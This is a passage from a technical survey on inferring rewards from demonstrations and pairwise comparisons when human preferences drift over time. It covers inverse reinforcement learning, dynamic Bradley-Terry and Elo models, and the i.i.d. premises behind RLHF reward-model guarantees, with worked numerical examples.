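The guarantee of reproducing average behaviour still holds almost unchanged. Abbeel and Ng derive the required number of demonstrations from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is from its expected value. The inequality needs independent trajectories with bounded features, but the trajectories need not come from the same distribution, so the same number of demonstrations gives an equally accurate estimate of μ̄. For any fixed w, the imitator still earns within ε of the demonstrations' average value under that w.

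This is enough for some purposes. A traffic planner who wants to know how a fleet of taxis spreads over a city needs only the fleet's average behaviour, and can use it as long as the mix of drivers and tastes stays the same.

The surviving guarantee is true, but it doesn't ensure that the imitator serves someone's present reward, because it compares the imitator with old demonstrations that people made for another purpose. In the two-period example, the demonstrations and the imitator's behaviour are both worth 1/2 on average under the second period's weights, while a demonstrator acting on the present reward earns 1.

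An inferred reward is even less reliable in a new environment, although transfer is one of the main reasons to infer a reward instead of copying behaviour. Arora and Doshi repeat Russell's argument that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward still applies. This argument assumes that the learner has found the reward someone actually has. Suppose pooled data from the two periods yield equal weights, (1/2, 1/2), and a new environment offers two options, with features (1, 0) and (0, 0.9). The pooled reward favours the first option, by 0.5 to 0.45. A person whose present weights are (0, 1) then gets 0 instead of 0.9, whereas in the old environment this person still received 1/2 from the imitator's mixed behaviour.

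### Partial identification under a constant reward

A fixed reward would not solve the transfer problem on its own, because demonstrations only partly identify it. Any reward that is the same everywhere, such as zero, makes every policy optimal. Excluding these rewards does not leave a single answer. Komanduru and Honorio show that if some reward makes the expert's policy strictly better than every alternative, then infinitely many do, even when rewards that differ only in scale count as one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, find that even infinite data does not remove the ambiguity, whether the data are demonstrations or comparisons between trajectories. How much this matters depends on the use. Two rewards with the same optimal policy are interchangeable for someone who only wants that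 policy in the same environment.

Suppose a person can press a left or a right button, and the left one opens the door to room A. The person always presses left. A reward for being in room A and a reward for pressing the left button explain this equally well, and watching for longer will not show which is correct. If someone rewires the buttons so that the left one opens room B, the two rewards lead to different actions.

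One response is to choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) defends one such choice because it minimises the average error when no other information is available, although it was already known to produce errors in some new environments. Another response is to observe the same person in a changed environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study demonstrators whose choices are partly random. They prove that demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, identify that reward up to a constant.

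*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of demonstrations this second approach needs by letting the learner choose where to request them. The learner first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly requests demonstrations in the environment where they would be most informative about the reward. After n rounds, the loss in the worst of these environments is roughly proportional to 1/n, and in experiments the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods. The expert's reward must be the same in all the environments.

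This remedy relies heavily on a constant reward, because demonstrations in different environments usually happen at different times. Suppose the person with the buttons wanted room A on Monday but wants room B on Tuesday, after the rewiring. They press left on both days, so a learner that assumes a constant reward wrongly infers that they like the left button itself. Smaller changes may do less harm. Villin and colleagues show that when the expert is not quite optimal for the assumed reward, the loss grows in proportion to the expert's suboptimality. A slight change of reward might affect the bound in the same way, since someone who acts on the new reward is slightly suboptimal under the old one.

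## When the reward varies across demonstrations or over time

A model of a person who wants room A on Monday and room B on Tuesday must have more than one reward. Researchers have built several such models, and each drops only part of the fixed-reward assumption.

| Model | Shared reward | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|
| One reward per demonstration, from a common prior | dropped | kept within each demonstration |
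| A few clusters of demonstrations | kept only within a cluster | kept within each demonstration |
| Weights that drift along a trajectory | kept | dropped |
| Segments of trajectories, grouped by type | kept only within a group | kept within each segment |
| A running estimate with a constant step size | kept | dropped, if the change is slow |

None of these models lets the trained system affect the demonstrator, so all of them keep the claim that the reward is uninfluenced.

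### Rewards that differ between demonstrations

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, give each demonstration its own reward function, drawn independently from a common distribution that the learner also estimates. The demonstrations can come from one expert doing several tasks or from several experts doing the same task. The common distribution lets the learner use one demonstration to interpret another. If nineteen librarians' demonstrations show that they like detail, the learner assigns a higher probability to the twentieth liking it too, though enough evidence from the twentieth can outweigh this. The model doesn't include dates, so it can represent someone who wants something different every month, but not a trend that would help to predict what they will want next month.

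Clustering assumes that many demonstrations come from only a few rewards. Babes-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues introduced such a method in 2011, and Vroman's *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2014) develops it further. The algorithm alternates between computing the probability that each trajectory belongs to each cluster, given the current rewards, and refitting each cluster's reward to the trajectories that probably belong to it. Suppose two clusters are equally common, and the reward is 0.8 higher for detailed choices in the first and 0.8 higher for short choices in the second. A trajectory with seven detailed choices and three short ones then has a 96% probability of belonging to the first cluster. Choi and Kim published a Bayesian version in 2012 that uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that lets the data determine the number of clusters.

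Clustering whole trajectories fails when someone's taste changes partway through one. A user who switches from preferring detail to preferring brevity after five of ten choices typically makes about five choices of each kind. The algorithm then gives the trajectory about a 50% probability of belonging to each cluster, although the user had a clear preference at every moment.

### Rewards that change within a trajectory

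Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward change at every step:

r_t(s) = α₁,t u₁(s) + … + α_K,t u_K(s)

Each u is a "goal map", which assigns a fixed reward to every location, and the weights α set how much each map counts at time t. Under the prior, each weight follows a random walk with small steps, so the reward changes gradually. With 127 locations and 20 time steps, a reward that can take a separate value at every location and time step has 2,540 unknown numbers, while two goal maps and their weights have 294.

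Ashwood and colleagues applied this model to mice that had explored a 127-node labyrinth in the dark for seven hours. One group of ten mice was thirsty and could find water at one end of the maze. From 160 of this group's trajectories, the method recovered one map that rewarded the water port and another that rewarded the way home. The water map had the larger weight at the start of a trip, and the home map had the larger weight after about six seconds. The model predicted held-out trajectories much better than two methods with a fixed reward did. However, the researchers had first selected trajectories that resembled one another, and they fitted a single set of weights to all of them, which varied only with the time since the trip began. Under this model, all the mice therefore still have the same reward at the same point in a trip.

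The mice's rewards may also seem to drift only because the model leaves out thirst, just as a person's reward for breakfast seems to change if the model leaves out hunger. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke and colleagues (2025) combine changing rewards with a memory of recent states, and report that this explains animal behaviour better than models without the memory. Researchers also disagree about whether rewards drift smoothly or switch suddenly. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) finds that sudden switches between a few rewards fit several animal datasets better than smooth drift.

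In *An Offline Time-aware Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Evolving Reward Functions*, Yang, Gao and Chi (2023) cut trajectories into segments and learned a policy for each type of segment. They studied when clinicians gave antibiotics to patients with suspected sepsis, using 195 patient records they judged to show effective treatment. They measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a moment when clinicians scheduled antibiotics above one when they did not. A single policy scored 0.817, and clustering whole patient records scored 0.807, which was not significantly different. The full method scored 0.905.

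This result supports modelling change within a trajectory, but it's weaker evidence that the clinicians' rewards changed. The method splits the records partly by the patients' measurements, so it may be finding stages of the disease. A clinician who always wants the patient to survive would still treat early infection and shock differently. A simpler version, which did not use estimated rewards to refine the splits, already scored 0.904.

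### Following a reward as it drifts

A learner that receives data continuously can keep a running estimate instead of modelling the whole history. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, studies algorithms that do this when the utility function changes over time. The observer sees noisy gradients of the utility, which contain much more information than ordinary choices.

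The simplest rule for following a drifting quantity uses a constant step size η:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (observation − old estimate)

With a constant step size η, old observations lose influence at a steady rate, whereas a plain average weights them all equally. Suppose the reward rises by 0.001 with each observation, and each observation has noise with a standard deviation of 1. After 10,000 observations, the plain average is about 5 below the current reward. In the long run, the constant-step estimate lags by 0.001/η and has noise with a standard deviation of √(η/(2 − η)). Reducing η from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the noise from 0.23 to 0.07 but increases the lag from 0.01 to 0.1. The best step size depends on how fast the reward drifts, which the learner usually doesn't know.

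### Why a time-varying reward needs structure

A reward that can change freely at every step explains almost anything. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known result about agents that value both reward and the randomness of their own choices. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function ν_t(s) of the time and state that is zero at the end. The policy is then optimal for the reward

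r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γ E[ν_{t+1}(s′)]

where E averages over the next state, s′. Setting ν to zero everywhere makes the reward of each action simply the logarithm of how often the person takes it. If a user picks detailed answers 69% of the time on Monday and 31% of the time on Tuesday, the detailed answer is worth −0.37 on Monday and −1.17 on Tuesday. This fits perfectly and explains nothing. In a grid of 25 cells over 50 time steps, ν contains 1,250 numbers that behaviour cannot determine.

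Shehab and colleagues choose among these rewards by adding one of two assumptions. The first is that the reward rarely switches. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending an interval for as long as a single constant reward can explain the policy within it. It then records a switch and starts a new interval. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and finds a solution with the fewest possible switches.

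This greedy approach works because whether a constant reward fits an interval doesn't depend on the values assigned to the states that follow it. Adding the same function of the state to ν at every step in an interval changes the reward by the same amount at every step, so a constant reward stays constant. The paper's proof adjusts only the last reward in the interval, which would itself create a switch, but shifting ν at every step instead fixes the proof. The theorem identifies the number of switches but not necessarily their times or the rewards between them. If several timings are possible, the algorithm returns the earliest.

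Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten simulated rewards in a 5 × 5 grid, each with five switches in 50 steps. Given the exact policy, it found every switch. Given demonstrations, it needed a very large number of them:

| Trajectories | Switches found, on average | Agreement with the true intervals (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
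| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

The algorithm never found more reward switches than there were, but with too little data it finds too few. Finding few switches is therefore weak evidence that a person's preferences were stable.

The alternative is to assume that all the rewards are combinations of a few features, as in the mouse study. A matrix whose columns are the rewards at different times then has a low rank. Minimising the rank exactly is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise a convex substitute, the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. The method finds both the features and their weights, and in the grid it recovered the two features the researchers had used. It cannot identify the features uniquely, because different sets can produce the same rewards.

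### A constant reward and a demonstrator who is still learning

Behaviour can also change while the reward stays the same. Giles and Chan, in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated demonstrators who improve with experience. In their simplest example, one button usually delivers an apple and the other a banana, but the outcomes swap with probability ε. At ε = 0.5, the buttons are equivalent, so an expert who knows this chooses at random and reveals nothing about which fruit they prefer. A learner who gets an apple from one button will tend to press it again if they prefer apples and try the other if they prefer bananas, so their changing behaviour reveals their preference.

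Whether learners reveal more about the reward than experts depends on the setting. In a 5 × 5 grid with 25 candidate rewards, learners could reveal more when both chose actions noisily, but experts revealed more when both chose reliably. In small random environments, a single learner trajectory contained less information than a single expert trajectory, but 200 learner trajectories together contained more than 200 from an expert. Giles and Chan suggest that an expert's trajectories keep providing the same kind of information, while a learner reacts to many different experiences.

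An observer benefits only if they recognise that the person is learning. After 181 trajectories, observers who mistook a learner for an expert, or an expert for a learner, gave the true reward a probability barely above the 4% that each reward in the grid started with. Getting the details of the learning process wrong did less harm. One parameter sets how much the simulated learners rely on the full outcome of each attempt. When its true value was 0.5, observers who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%. However, all of these demonstrators were simulated with standard learning algorithms, which people may not follow.

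If an observer instead allows the reward to vary, the formula above will give a reward that fits a learner's behaviour, but the observer will interpret the learner's early mistakes as what the learner wanted at the time.

### Taxi drivers in Shenzhen

The same ambiguity arises in data from real drivers. Pan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting the Learning Curve of Taxi Drivers*, used GPS records from 17,877 taxis in Shenzhen, China, to estimate drivers' preferences month by month. They described each place and time by ten features. Four concerned the driver's routine, such as the distance from home, and six concerned the work, such as the number of pickups, the usual trip length and the traffic.

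Pan and colleagues took the 3,000 drivers with the highest hourly earnings in each month and found 2,151 who qualified in both July and December 2016. They compared the 200 whose hourly earnings had risen most with 200 whose earnings had hardly changed. Among the improving drivers, no preference changed significantly within the first three months. Over longer gaps, their preferences about pickups, trip time and traffic changed significantly, while those about their own routine did not. None of the stable drivers' preferences changed significantly. One improving driver, whose earnings rose from 41.84 to 52.24 yuan an hour, began looking for passengers in busier areas during the morning rush.

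These drivers may have wanted more money per hour all along and learned where to earn it. Pan and colleagues treat a driver's knowledge as a set of preferences. Their method assumes that each driver's policy has settled, which is why they chose high earners, but drivers whose earnings are rising fastest are the least likely to have a settled policy. Selecting drivers by their improvement also favours those whose behaviour changed. The fitted weights did change, which matters to anyone who uses them to predict where drivers will go, but this doesn't show that the drivers' goals changed.

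### Whether a time-varying reward is the safer assumption

Given unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose, allowing the reward to vary over time is generally safer than assuming it is constant, because a constant reward is a special case of a time-varying one. But when data are limited, the extra freedom makes the estimates noisier. Suppose a user who prefers detail by about 0.8 makes 100 choices a month for a year. An estimate from a single month has a standard error of about 0.22, compared with about 0.06 for an estimate that pools the whole year. The pooled estimate is closer to the truth in a typical month unless the monthly preference typically strays more than about 0.2 from the year's average.

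Letting the reward vary also makes a model harder to refute. Krishnamurthy presents Afriat's theorem, which gives the exact conditions under which a single utility function can explain a set of purchases. Suppose a shopper has 9 dollars to spend on each of two days. On the first day, apples cost 2 dollars and bananas cost 1, and the shopper buys four apples and one banana. On the second day, the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys one apple and four bananas. On each day, the other basket would have cost only 6 dollars, so no constant utility that always increases with more fruit can explain both purchases. A separate utility for each day can explain them, but it could also have explained almost any other pair of purchases.

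The result of Cao and colleagues about combining evidence from different environments also cannot be used if the reward can vary. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn that result into an easily checked test for any two environments, but the test no longer applies if the experts' rewards can differ freely. They also prove that when part of the state, such as the season, changes regardless of what anyone does, no number of experts is enough to fully identify a reward that depends on it. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant to every winter reward changes no choice, but it prevents an observer from telling whether the person is better off in winter or summer.

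Shehab and colleagues learned fixed and time-varying rewards in one grid and tested them in two others, one with extra walls and one with "sticky" cells that are hard to leave. They scored each reward by how well its optimal policy predicted the behaviour of an agent with the true, time-varying reward. Their low-rank reward came close to the best possible score in both grids. Ashwood and colleagues' drifting reward beat a fixed reward in the sticky grid (−1.278 against −1.328, where higher is better) but lost to it in the walled one (−1.355 against −1.324). In the walled grid, it also did worse than reusing the old policy, which scored −1.285. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the fixed-reward method was given the true features, but it shows that a model with a changing reward can transfer worse than one with a fixed reward, even when the true reward changes.

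## Bradley-Terry and Boltzmann models: the missing time index

A learner can look for a change of reward within a demonstration because it is a long record. A comparison is only a single choice, and the standard method for fitting comparisons ignores when the person made it.

### A likelihood made of counts

Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley-Terry model in 1929 to rate players in tournaments, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, derives its likelihood for players, and the same steps work for responses. Let r_i be the reward of option i, so that i beats j with probability σ(r_i − r_j). If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole record is a product with one such factor per comparison. Every comparison in which i beat j contributes the same factor, so

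L(r) = ∏ σ(r_i − r_j)^(w_ij)

where w_ij is the number of times i beat j. The dates have dropped out. A record in which A wins seven times and then loses three times has the same likelihood as one in which the losses come first.

Since log σ(r_i − r_j) equals r_i − log(e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)), the logarithm of the likelihood is

log L(r) = Σ W_i r_i − Σ m_ij log(e^(r_i) + e^(r_j))

where W_i is option i's total number of wins, m_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j, and the second sum counts each pair once. For a given schedule of comparisons, the fit therefore depends only on how often each option won, and not even on which opponents it beat. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

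W_i = Σ_j m_ij σ(r_i − r_j)

so the fitted model predicts exactly as many wins for each option as it actually had.

Newman repeats Zermelo's condition that a finite maximum requires a chain of wins from every option to every other. If A beats B every time, the estimated difference between them is infinite. Pooling comparisons from different years can hide this. If A wins every comparison in one year and B wins every comparison in the next, each year alone gives an infinite difference, in opposite directions, but the two years together give a modest finite one.

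In RLHF most of these counts are 0 or 1. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* notes that N responses typically receive only about N/2 comparisons, so a neural network has to generalize from one response to similar ones. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual loss as the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. The order of the comparisons does not affect this average, and r does not take time as an input. If similar responses win in one year and lose in the next, the network therefore fits a compromise between the two years' preferences.

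### Boltzmann choice and the rationality coefficient

The Boltzmann choice model covers any number of options. A person picks option i from a set with probability

exp(c × r_i) / Σ_j exp(c × r_j)

where c is the rationality coefficient. At c = 0 every option is equally likely, and as c grows the person picks the best option almost every time. With c = 1 and rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. With only two options, the formula reduces to σ(c × (r_i − r_j)), which is the Bradley-Terry model with rewards multiplied by c.

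Comparisons determine only the product of c and the reward difference. A difference of 2 with c = 0.5 gives the same choices as a difference of 1 with c = 1, so most reward models set c to 1 and learn rewards that already include this factor. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* attributes the randomness to annotators' biases and assumes that the difference between an annotator's biases towards two responses is an independent draw from one logistic distribution. The spread of the biases then corresponds to 1/c. A bias that many annotators share in the same month, for example after a news story, violates the independence assumption.

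Adding the same constant to every reward also leaves the choices unchanged. Newman removes this ambiguity by making the scores add up to zero. When rewards can change over time, the constant can be different at every date. Someone whose opinion of all the assistant's answers falls by the same amount makes the same comparisons as someone whose opinion has not changed, so we cannot tell the two apart even from perfectly dated comparisons.

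### Old labels that outvote new ones

This example and the next are illustrations with made-up numbers and come from no published study. Suppose a person preferred A to B 80% of the time in an old period and prefers it 20% of the time now, and the dataset contains three times as many old comparisons as new ones. The pooled rate is

(3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) / 4 = 0.65

The fitted reward difference is log(0.65/0.35), or +0.62. The current difference is log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. A system that uses the pooled estimate will offer A to someone who now prefers B four times out of five.

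With more data in the same proportions, the usual standard error of the estimate falls from about 0.10 at 400 comparisons to about 0.01 at 40,000, but the estimate stays 2.0 away from the present value. Fitting only the 100 new comparisons in the smaller dataset would do better, since it gives an estimate centred near −1.39 with a standard error of 0.25.

The pooled estimate also differs from the average reward difference, which is +0.69 in this example. The fit averages probabilities, which flatten out near 0 and 1, so strong preferences affect the estimate less than in proportion to their size. Suppose the difference is +4 in a quarter of the data and −1 in the rest. The average difference is +0.25, but A wins only 45% of the comparisons and the fitted difference is −0.21. Someone relying on this estimate would wrongly choose B, even if their goal were to maximize the person's average reward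 over the whole period.

### A cycle that no single reward can express

Now take three options and three periods of equal length. The rewards of A, B and C are (2, 1, 0) in period 1, (0, 2, 1) in period 2 and (1, 0, 2) in period 3. Every pair is compared equally often in every period.

| Comparison | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 73.1% | 11.9% | 73.1% | 52.7% |
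| B beats C | 73.1% | 73.1% | 11.9% | 52.7% |
| C beats A | 11.9% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 52.7% |

In the pooled data, A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. No single reward function can reproduce this cycle, because it would need r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A. Each option wins half of its comparisons overall, so the fit returns three equal rewards, which implies that the person has no preferences even though they had a clear favourite at every moment.

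The cycle is weak evidence that one reward is not enough. An analyst without dates would need roughly 900 comparisons of each pair to have an 80% chance of detecting the cycle at the 5% significance level, while about a dozen dated comparisons of each pair would be enough to show that the win rates differ between periods.

Other reward changes cannot be detected by any test on undated counts. If the rewards for three options are (2, 1, 0) in half of the data and (0, 1, 2) in the other half, every pooled win rate is 50%, and the Bradley-Terry model fits the counts perfectly with equal rewards. With only two options, the model always fits undated counts perfectly, however the rewards changed over time.

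### Drift that looks like noise

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that standard preference optimization treats changes in preferences as label noise. In the 80-to-20 example, an analyst who knows the old reward difference of 1.39 and assumes it still holds can explain the pooled rate of 65% by lowering the rationality coefficient from 1 to 0.45. If the analyst instead allows for random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did when they assumed a 10% chance of one, they would infer that the person answers at random half of the time. Both explanations fit the counts exactly, but both are wrong because the person's preference changed.

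Mistaking drift for noise matters because the two need opposite treatment. Averaging more labels reduces noise, but when preferences drift, the old labels are out of date. Cleaning the data can make the problem worse. If an engineer deletes every label that disagrees with the fitted preference for A, this removes 20% of the old labels and 80% of the new ones, leaving no evidence that anyone preferred B.

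Recording the date of each comparison would prevent this mistake. With 300 old comparisons and 100 new ones, the gap of 60 percentage points has a standard error of about 5 points. But dates show only that the labelling rule changed. A fall from 80% to 60% could mean that the person cares less about the difference or chooses less carefully, since both reduce the product of c and the reward difference. A fall to 20% is easier to interpret, because no positive c can reverse a preference. Even then, the analyst has to check that the same people labelled similar prompts in both periods.

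*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight large datasets, seven from games and sports and one from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between answers from two language models. The test split each dataset at random, estimated ratings from one half, and checked whether these ratings improved predictions in the other half beyond those of a Bradley-Terry model fitted to that half. If the Bradley-Terry model were true, they could do so only by chance. The test rejected Bradley-Terry on all seven game and sports datasets. On Chatbot Arena, which had about 1.5 million votes on 129 language models, only a second version of the test, which looked for cycles, rejected it. With so many votes, even a tiny departure from Bradley-Terry is detectable, and a rating system that allows for cycles did not predict the votes any better.

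These rejections do not show that anything changed over time, since a constant pattern of cycles would also cause them. Tang and colleagues also used Elo ratings, which depend on the order of games, to test whether order mattered in chess. Ratings computed from 11.6 million online games in their true order differed clearly from those computed from 100 random shuffles. Changes in skill or in who played whom could explain the difference.

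### Letting the reward depend on the date

The dynamic Bradley-Terry model restores the missing argument:

P(i beats j at time t) = σ(r_i(t) − r_j(t))

If rewards can change freely from one date to the next and each date has only one comparison, the best-fitting reward difference on every date is plus or minus infinity. Every usable version of the model therefore limits how rewards can change over time.

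*Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (Bong, Li and colleagues, 2020) assumes that win probabilities change gradually, by at most a constant times the elapsed time. To estimate the rewards at time t, it replaces each count w_ij with a weighted count that gives the most weight to comparisons close to t, then fits the ordinary model. A bandwidth sets how quickly the weights fall with distance from t. The method works even when comparisons are sparse, because only the smoothed counts have to contain a chain of wins from every option to every other. However, the proof of its accuracy assumes that every pair is compared throughout the period.

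Bong and colleagues simulated 50 teams whose strengths drifted over 50 dates, with one game per pair on each date. Separate fits for each date misplaced a team by 3.75 ranks on average, and fits smoothed across dates by 2.29. When the simulated win probabilities did not follow the Bradley-Terry model at any date, these errors rose to 10.70 and 5.48. The smoothed fits could miss small changes in the ranking, while the separate fits showed many changes that had not happened. Halving the error of the smoothed fits takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for a constant reward.

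In *Dynamic Bradley–Terry modelling of sports tournaments*, Cattelan, Varin and Firth (2013) make a stronger assumption, that a team's ability is a weighted average of its past results:

new ability = λ × β × last result + (1 − λ) × old ability

Here the last result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and β converts results into ability. Home and away games have separate values of λ and β, so the model uses the same four parameters for all 30 teams in the National Basketball Association (NBA). In the 2009–2010 season, the estimates of λ were 0.043 at home and 0.025 away, so a result lost half its influence after about 16 home games or 27 away games.

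For the second half of that season, Cattelan and colleagues predicted each day's games from all the earlier ones. The dynamic model had an average error (a Brier score, where 0 is perfect) of 0.421, compared with 0.409 for a static model with a separate constant ability for each team. In Italian football the two models had nearly the same error. A model with changing abilities can therefore predict slightly worse than one with constant abilities, at least within a season. This doesn't show that abilities were constant, because the dynamic model also lacks a separate parameter for each team and ignores the strength of past opponents.

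Applied to preferences, the formula would also imply that choosing an option makes a person more likely to choose it again. This describes a habit, but it doesn't account for a person who changes their mind after reading a book.

### Ratings that update after each result

The Elo system, which chess organisations have used for decades, updates both players' ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + η × (result − predicted probability of winning)

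This is the constant-step rule for following a drifting quantity, applied to ratings. With η = 0.1, the rating of a player with a 69% chance of winning rises by 0.031 after a win and falls by 0.069 after a defeat. The order of games matters, unlike in the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit.

*A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (Duffield, Power and Rimella, 2023) describes a statistical model behind ratings of this kind. Each player's skill follows a random walk, and its change over a time s has a standard deviation of τ√s. Setting τ = 0 gives the static Bradley-Terry model, in which uncertainty about a player's skill shrinks towards zero as games accumulate. Duffield and colleagues consider this unrealistic. With τ above zero, uncertainty grows again whenever the player is inactive. Analysts can estimate τ from past results, provided that skills keep changing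 at about the same rate.

This model also assumes that each player's skill changes independently of other players' skills, which is reasonable for chess players but doubtful for responses. When a user comes to prefer brevity, the reward of every short answer changes at once. A better model would therefore let the weights on features drift over time, as Ashwood and colleagues did when modeling mice.

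LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a move in the opposite direction, from Elo to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which assumes constant ratings. A constant rating suits a language model with fixed weights better than it suits a chess player, but the model's rating still depends on who votes and what they ask, and both can change.

None of these methods easily handles a sudden reversal. If the 400 comparisons from the 80-to-20 example arrive in order and each counts for 2% less than the next, the weighted estimate is −0.95, which has the right sign but is well short of −1.39. If each counts for 5% less, the estimate is −1.36, but it is based on the equivalent of only about 39 comparisons and has a standard error of 0.4. NS-DPO, Son and colleagues' training method, discounts old comparisons in the same way.

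### Bradley-Terry as a fitting device

One defence of the static model is that it can be useful without describing people accurately. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* argues that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward is sufficient. Bong and colleagues prove their results without assuming that the Bradley-Terry model holds. They estimate the scores that come closest to the true win probabilities at each date. Tang and colleagues defend Elo similarly, and in seven of their eight datasets Elo or a closely related system predicted results better than more flexible systems did.

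This defence works against the complaint that human choices do not follow a logistic curve, but it does not deal with the missing date. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* considers a Gaussian curve and an ordinary classifier as alternatives, but both would also average old and new labels. In the 80-to-20 example, the pooled fit gets even the ranking wrong. The estimate also depends on how the developer collected the data. Three old labels for every new one give +0.62, equal numbers give 0, and three new labels for every old one give −0.62, although the person's history is the same in all three cases.

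Tang and colleagues show that Elo is a form of online gradient descent, a method that adjusts its parameters a little after each observation. With N players and T games, its average prediction loss exceeds that of the best fixed ratings by at most a constant times √(N/T), even if the Bradley-Terry model is false and skills change. But the best fixed ratings may themselves be poor. In the 80-to-20 example, the best fixed prediction is 65%, with an average loss of 0.647, compared with 0.693 for a coin flip and 0.500 for a forecaster who knew the current preference. The theorem also uses steps that shrink over time, so later results move the ratings less, whereas following a drifting preference requires steps that stay large.

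The defence works better when a preference weakens without reversing. Suppose the preference for A falls from 80% to 60%, again with three old labels for every new one. The pooled rate is 75%, which gives a fitted reward difference of 1.10, whereas the current preference implies 0.41. A system that only picks the better option will still choose A, but one that weighs the size of the difference against a penalty, such as the KL term in RLHF, will favour A too strongly.

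## Independent and identically distributed comparisons in reward-model guarantees

A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons can be wrong because there are too few labels or because the labels come from different rewards. The usual guarantees limit only the first kind of error. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove a standard guarantee in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, and the proof is short enough to show where each premise is used.

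### The bound and its premises

The theorem has four premises:

- The reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ* · φ(x, y), where φ lists d known features and has length at most L. In a language model, this corresponds to training only the last layer.
- The true weights θ* have length at most B.
- Prompts come from a fixed distribution ρ, and the two responses come from a fixed distribution given the prompt.
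- Each label follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same θ*, independently of the other labels.

Let zᵢ be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison i, and let S be the average of the matrices zᵢzᵢᵀ over all n comparisons. If S is invertible, then with probability at least 1 − δ the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ satisfies

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_S ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

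where C is a universal constant and γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)). (The published statement has LB in place of 2LB, but the proof gives 2LB.) If S is not invertible, a similar bound holds with a small extra term.

The norm on the left depends on the data. For any vector v, ‖v‖_S is the root-mean-square of zᵢ · v, so ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_S is the typical error in the predicted reward difference, averaged over the pairs that people compared. Halving this error takes four times as many comparisons.

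The constant γ is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest reward difference the premises allow. Dividing by γ multiplies the bound by about 10 if that difference is 2, and by about 22,000 if it is 10. The second factor is so large because people almost always choose the better option when the difference is 10, so their labels reveal little about its size. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the error shrinks than for predicting how large it is.

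The guarantee also assumes that the reward is linear. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues obtain a bound with a term that does not vanish as the number of comparisons n grows, and they leave open whether that term can be removed.

### From an accurate estimate to a good policy

A small average error on the compared pairs does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues show this with four responses whose true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. People compare the first with the second n − 1 times and the second with the third once. The second response has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison, and if it wins, the fitted reward ranks the first or second response highest. Both have true rewards at least 1 below that of the best response, so the average loss stays above 0.1 for every n.

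A pessimistic learner avoids this mistake by keeping every θ within the error bound, scoring each policy by its lowest value under any of them, and picking the policy with the highest score. The first two responses score badly because their value depends on the single comparison. The fourth scores well, even though nobody compared it with anything, because its features differ from the third's exactly as the first's differ from the second's.

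For this learner, the loss relative to the best policy π* is at most a constant times the estimation bound, multiplied by a coverage factor:

‖S^(−1/2) (E[φ(x, π*(x))] − v)‖

E is the average over prompts from ρ, and v is a reference vector that the analyst may choose. The factor is small if the labelled comparisons cover the features that the best policy relies on. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this dependence on d, n and coverage by more than a constant factor.

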